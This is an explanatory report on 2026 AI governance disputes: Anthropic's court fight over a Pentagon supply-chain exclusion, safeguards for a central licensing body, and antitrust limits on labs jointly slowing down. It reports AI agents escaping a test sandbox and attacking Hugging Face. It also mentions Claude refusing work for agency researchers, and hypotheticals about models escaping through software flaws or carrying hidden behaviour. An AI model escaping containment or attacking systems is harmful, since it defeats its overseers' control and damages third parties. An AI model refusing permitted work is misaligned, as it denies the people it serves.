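The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the government in the other case on 25 September, by two votes to one, applying a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority held that the law does not require a malicious supplier, and that a reasonable fear that Claude might refuse to work during an operation was enough. The majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at another agency. Lin had found that this agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law required malice. At the hearing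 in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

The results conflict less than they seem to. The Department could keep Claude out of its own systems and supply chain, but Lin struck down the order that told contractors to shun Anthropic altogether. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

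Most of the outside groups that filed briefs backed Anthropic. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) lists among the company's supporters the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute, Microsoft, former military leaders, Catholic theologians, a union of government employees and nearly 50 employees of Google and OpenAI. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology also backed it (ACLU and CDT, *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket records one brief for the Pentagon, from Thayer, in the months before the September ruling. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the court to reconsider, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal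 AI Procurement*. One of them, Susan Rice, had also signed the statement on superintelligence.

This support crossed the usual divide, but it was mostly for a legal principle. The free speech groups wanted to stop the government from punishing a critic, and the software industry wanted predictable contracts. The Google and OpenAI employees did defend the two limits themselves. Four rights groups, including Access Now and the Center for Constitutional Rights, refused to back either side. They argued that the military's use of Claude to select targets was already illegal, because it left people too little time to judge whether an attack was lawful. They saw Anthropic as a military contractor that disagreed with its customer about two clauses, and they accused both parties of jointly committing war crimes in the war in Iran.

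The dispute gives people worried about concentrated power a reason not to trust either side alone. A few unelected executives set the company's limits, an arrangement that ethics critics objected to in 2023. But the government responded to public criticism with penalties far beyond the loss of a contract. A licensing office that answered to the same president could have refused to license Anthropic's next model and called that a safety decision.

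Anthropic could also afford to resist. Its contract with the Department was worth up to $200 million over two years, when its annualised revenue was $14 billion. A start-up that depended on the Pentagon would have had to give in. Harris and Cho note that the conflict even brought new customers, since Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after the ban. But the refusal did not deny the Pentagon anything for long, because OpenAI signed its own agreement and other companies followed.

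A single national project would have removed this limited resistance. There would have been no company to bring a lawsuit, and engineers who objected would have been government employees, whose criticism of the government American courts protect less strongly than other people's. Much of the evidence would also have been secret. Anthropic's defeat in Washington suggests that judges defer to the executive even when the objector is a rich company with public support.

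### Safeguards inside a central body

A licensing office or a single project would also need safeguards of the kind Forethought suggested against one leader ordering an army of machines. Dividing control is the most obvious safeguard, but it works only if the people who share control are independent of one another. Suppose three bodies must all approve a decision, and a president has a 10% chance of controlling each one. If the bodies are independent, his chance of controlling all three is 0.1%. If he appoints all three heads and can dismiss them, it may be close to 10%. Fixed terms, appointments by different branches of government and dismissal only for misconduct therefore matter more than the number of bodies that must approve.

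Legislators could have different people write the licensing standards and grant the licenses, and let a court hear appeals. Lin's ruling suggests that officials should have to give their evidence and reasons, and hear the company's reply, before they act. In an emergency they could act first, but the order should expire after a few weeks unless a judge renews it. The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lasted only 18 days because the government chose to lift it.

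A single project would need a similar division of control over the model. No official should be able to copy the weights, change the model's instructions or start a large training run without approval from another institution. Its founders could also limit the project's role. One suggestion is that it should only carry out pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, and then license the result on equal terms to companies that would adapt and sell it. The project could not then charge monopoly prices for finished products or reserve the best services for favoured customers. However, it would still decide who got a licence and would have the strongest model before anyone else.

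Outside auditors could have helped both sides in the Anthropic case. The judges in Washington worried that they were dealing with what one of them, Neomi Rao, called "a fundamental black box". A qualified auditor with access to the model could have tested how often it refused military tasks and whether anyone had planted hidden behaviour. That would have given the courts evidence beyond competing claims about trust. The military's version of Claude records risk scores for the requests it receives, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. An inspector with a security clearance who reported to Congress could check those records for signs of domestic surveillance. Auditors are useful only if the agency they examine cannot choose them, dismiss them or classify everything they find.

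Buying from several suppliers protects a government against a flaw or hidden loyalty in one company's system, and stops any one company from dictating terms. It gives the public less protection against the government. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors that had never raised its concerns, and in January he had ordered that every AI contract include the "any lawful use" clause. Eight suppliers that all accept that clause will place no more limits on surveillance than one would. Companies competing for the same contracts also have a reason to drop conditions the buyer dislikes. Armstrong and his co-authors worried about the effect of the same competitive pressure on safety.

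Limits on the state's use of AI therefore need to be set in law, so that they apply to every supplier and to a public laboratory. Congress could, for example, require agencies to get a warrant before buying records of Americans' movements and web browsing. That would close the gap Amodei described without giving him a veto, and the Pentagon could not avoid the rule by changing suppliers.

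## The dispute over companies agreeing to slow down

In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies said their industry was moving too fast. None of them wanted to slow down much alone, so they proposed to do it together, with the government's help. But competition (antitrust) law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less, and critics thought the companies were asking permission to form a cartel.

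### Why a company that slows down alone loses

Suppose two laboratories each choose whether to race or slow down, and each gets points that reflect both its profits and its share of any disaster. If both race, each gets 2 points. If both slow down, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Whatever its rival does, a laboratory gains a point by racing, so both race and get 2 points when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI. Both laboratories would be better off with an agreement to slow down if each could check that the other was complying and neither could break it without a substantial loss.

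Two shops that compete on price face the same problem as the laboratories. Each would earn more if both kept prices high, but each gains by undercutting the other. Competition law deliberately bars them from agreeing on prices, because customers benefit when they compete. The points in the example count only what the laboratories get, so they don't show whether an agreement would be good for anyone else. That depends mainly on how dangerous the race is.

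OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down on their own in 2026, but only briefly. In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI then paused part of its training. Anthropic later postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but continued smaller research projects, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that closed models are about four months ahead of open ones, so a six-week delay would use up about a third of a closed developer's lead, and a year's delay would be three times as long as the lead itself.

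Anthropic wrote in June that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a better way to decide what to do next. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the 2023 pause letter failed because no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow.

### From the employees' letter to the White House

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter signed in July by employees of AI companies, warns that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control it. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for a deliberate slowdown, in case the world needs one. Such tools might include a way to check that a rival is not secretly training a new model. The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories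 include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Laura Weidinger, who is known for research on the ethical and social risks of language models. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, roughly the access that employees have. Amodei compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large American banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common limits. If a model could break into computers at a certain success rate, for example, its developer would have to show that the model was under control before developing it further. The companies might also limit the compute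 they used for training and the use of AI to improve AI. The third step was an agreement with authoritarian governments, backed by inspections.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, but Amodei accepted that some of the other measures would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust law. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Neither endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, named competition, the profit motive and Donald Trump's opposition as obstacles.

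On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these measures limits how fast the companies develop models. The accord is voluntary, and *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) describes it as self-regulatory.

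Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. By then he was asking Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training runs and releases. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. On the same day Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Congress had not passed any of these proposals by early December.

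### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few types, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' motives. Felstead thinks a court could treat a joint pause this way, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

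Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In the 1970s an association of engineers defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 as a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act. Felstead concedes that judges might be more lenient about AI, because most victims of a catastrophe would have had no dealings with the companies. But a company that relied on such leniency would risk years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general and private citizens can also sue when the federal government chooses not to.

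Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI within days of Amodei's first essay, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The suit may well fail, since executives can state the same opinion without having agreed on anything, but it shows why the companies' lawyers are nervous.

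American antitrust law has no exemption that clearly covers a slowdown. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to joint research, and ventures that notify the government are liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. Holland & Knight consider this partial protection, and the Act is poorly suited to a promise to do less research. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, before further negotiations.

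A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which gives the department's opinion of a planned agreement. A favourable letter does not bind private plaintiffs, though it may persuade a judge. The department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are updating their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Most of the antitrust experts whom the chamber, a business lobby, consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. One said that industries had long used safety as a cover for rules that kept competitors out.

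The European Union's rules are wider in some ways and more flexible in others. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union includes agreements to limit production, "technical development" or investment among those it prohibits. Coordinating conduct or exchanging information may break this rule even without a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that EU competition officials have emphasised this point about software that sets prices. But an agreement is lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition.

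European authorities have applied these conditions to companies that agreed to make less. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefit. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice took a much harsher view of Irish beef processors who had agreed to cut capacity, even though their industry had too much. A limit on training frontier models would be harder to defend than the washing-machine agreement because the laboratories would be giving up their best products.

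In a 2021 article for the Yale Journal of Law and Technology that dealt mainly with EU law, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined ways AI developers might cooperate on safety. They argued that most of the conflict with competition law was avoidable if companies designed their cooperation carefully and authorities explained in advance what they would accept. Current US antitrust officials lean the same way. Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, has offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

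### Sharing test results and capping training runs

Suppose three laboratories agree to share the results of safety tests. One of them finds that its model can escape from a test environment through a flaw in the software that downloads code. The laboratory tells the others what the flaw is, how often the model exploited it and how to fix it. The report leaves out the model's release date, cost and customers. The others fix their own systems and still decide for themselves what to build.

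This agreement is probably lawful in the United States. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks, and a report on an escaping model contains much the same kind of information. The report would be legally riskier if it also revealed that the laboratory planned to release the model in March, because rivals could adjust their own plans. In September OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express.

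Suppose the three companies had each planned to spend $3 billion on a training run, but agree that for one year none will spend more than $1 billion on one. Each saves $2 billion, and none can use the year to overtake the market leader with a much larger run. Customers wait longer for a better model and may pay more for the ones they have. The companies would gain from this cap even if the danger were imaginary, so a court would be suspicious. In the United States, the cap would probably look like a limit on output, and the EU's treaty explicitly covers limits on technical development.

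Sharing test results would do much less to slow the race. A laboratory that learned of a dangerous flaw would still lose customers if it paused to look for more flaws. A cap could give all three laboratories time, but only if they could detect cheating, so they would have to report their spending, admit inspectors and agree on penalties. Felstead points out that these arrangements would also help prove an illegal agreement. A scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett falls between the two. In one version, each laboratory signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and tells developers when to pause. That would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

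If Congress imposed the same $1 billion cap, the antitrust problem would mostly disappear, because obeying a law is not conspiring. Smaller companies, unions and customers could also argue against the bill before it passed, and voters could oppose its sponsors afterwards, whereas none of them would have a say in a contract between three laboratories.

### Who would decide what counts as danger

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called the combination of regulation and an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from challengers. His Democratic predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws covered dangerous products. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse". Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few companies with shared commercial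 interests write the rules. Amodei had asked only for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption.

Ethics critics had made a similar objection to the pause letter, and some repeated it in 2026. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives are driving a dangerous race. But he notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public, and a company in the lead has the most to gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position. He advises taking Amodei's essay "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power".

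A defence of Anthropic archived by the newsletter The Code replies that the company tries to slow the leaders down and spare smaller rivals. It cites California's SB 53, which exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and describes a form of pacing that would restrain only the best models while others caught up. A cartel would not normally help its competitors, but leading companies might prefer a limit they all share to a race that any of them could lose. David Sacks, who advises Trump on science and technology, complained that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's rules but makers of small custom models cannot, which would be a fair complaint if the rules applied to everyone.

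A draft bill that Anthropic gave members of Congress would apply only to the largest developers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The framework behind it, which Anthropic published in June, covers only companies that train very large models and have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. These limits largely answer Sacks's objection, but the draft supports the critics' claim that a leading company is defining the danger. The government could block a model only if officials could foresee that it might soon cause losses above $1 billion, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. As with SB 1047, discrimination would not count, however many people it affected. The bill would also override some state laws on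 disclosing risks and reporting incidents.

Only the Commerce Department could act under the draft, and it would need an order from a federal judge. This limit would benefit Anthropic by protecting it from another order like June's, which led it to turn off two models. It would also benefit the public by stopping a president from shutting down a company that had annoyed him, at least until a judge had seen the evidence.

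Supporters rely heavily on outside evaluators to keep the companies honest. Independent evaluators who can read internal records could expose a laboratory that exaggerated a danger to hold back rivals, or hid one to get ahead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* alleges that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister, the company's president. It also says that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. Neither claim shows that anyone has distorted an evaluation, though a contract of that size would give Accenture a reason to please its client. Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report imminent dangers to it within 72 hours, but registration alone does not make an evaluator independent.

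Some safety advocates criticise Anthropic for different reasons. Mowshowitz, a writer who fears an AI catastrophe, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company's standards are "woefully inadequate" and that its efforts to stay at the frontier encourage others to race. He and Karpf disagree about how dangerous AI is likely to become, but neither wants to leave the matter to Anthropic's judgement.

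On 30 September the FTC confirmed its own investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over the risks their technology might pose to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The investigation began in the summer, before Amodei's essay, so the essay cannot have caused it, and the investigation's stated subject is not collusion. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, explains that it is also separate from the agency's 2024 study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. The investigation also covers METR, according to Capelouto and Gold (2026) in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, so the FTC is examining one of the evaluators that would help watch the companies.

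Opponents of corporate power have also proposed that the government set the rules. Democratic representative Pramila Jayapal would require AI companies to have a public charter and to include union and public-interest representatives on their boards, and would bar any company from owning both AI models and the infrastructure behind them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her plan is only a framework so far. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for binding rules on frontier models. But with 56 of the 100 Senate seats, Democrats would need many Republican votes to override a veto by Trump.
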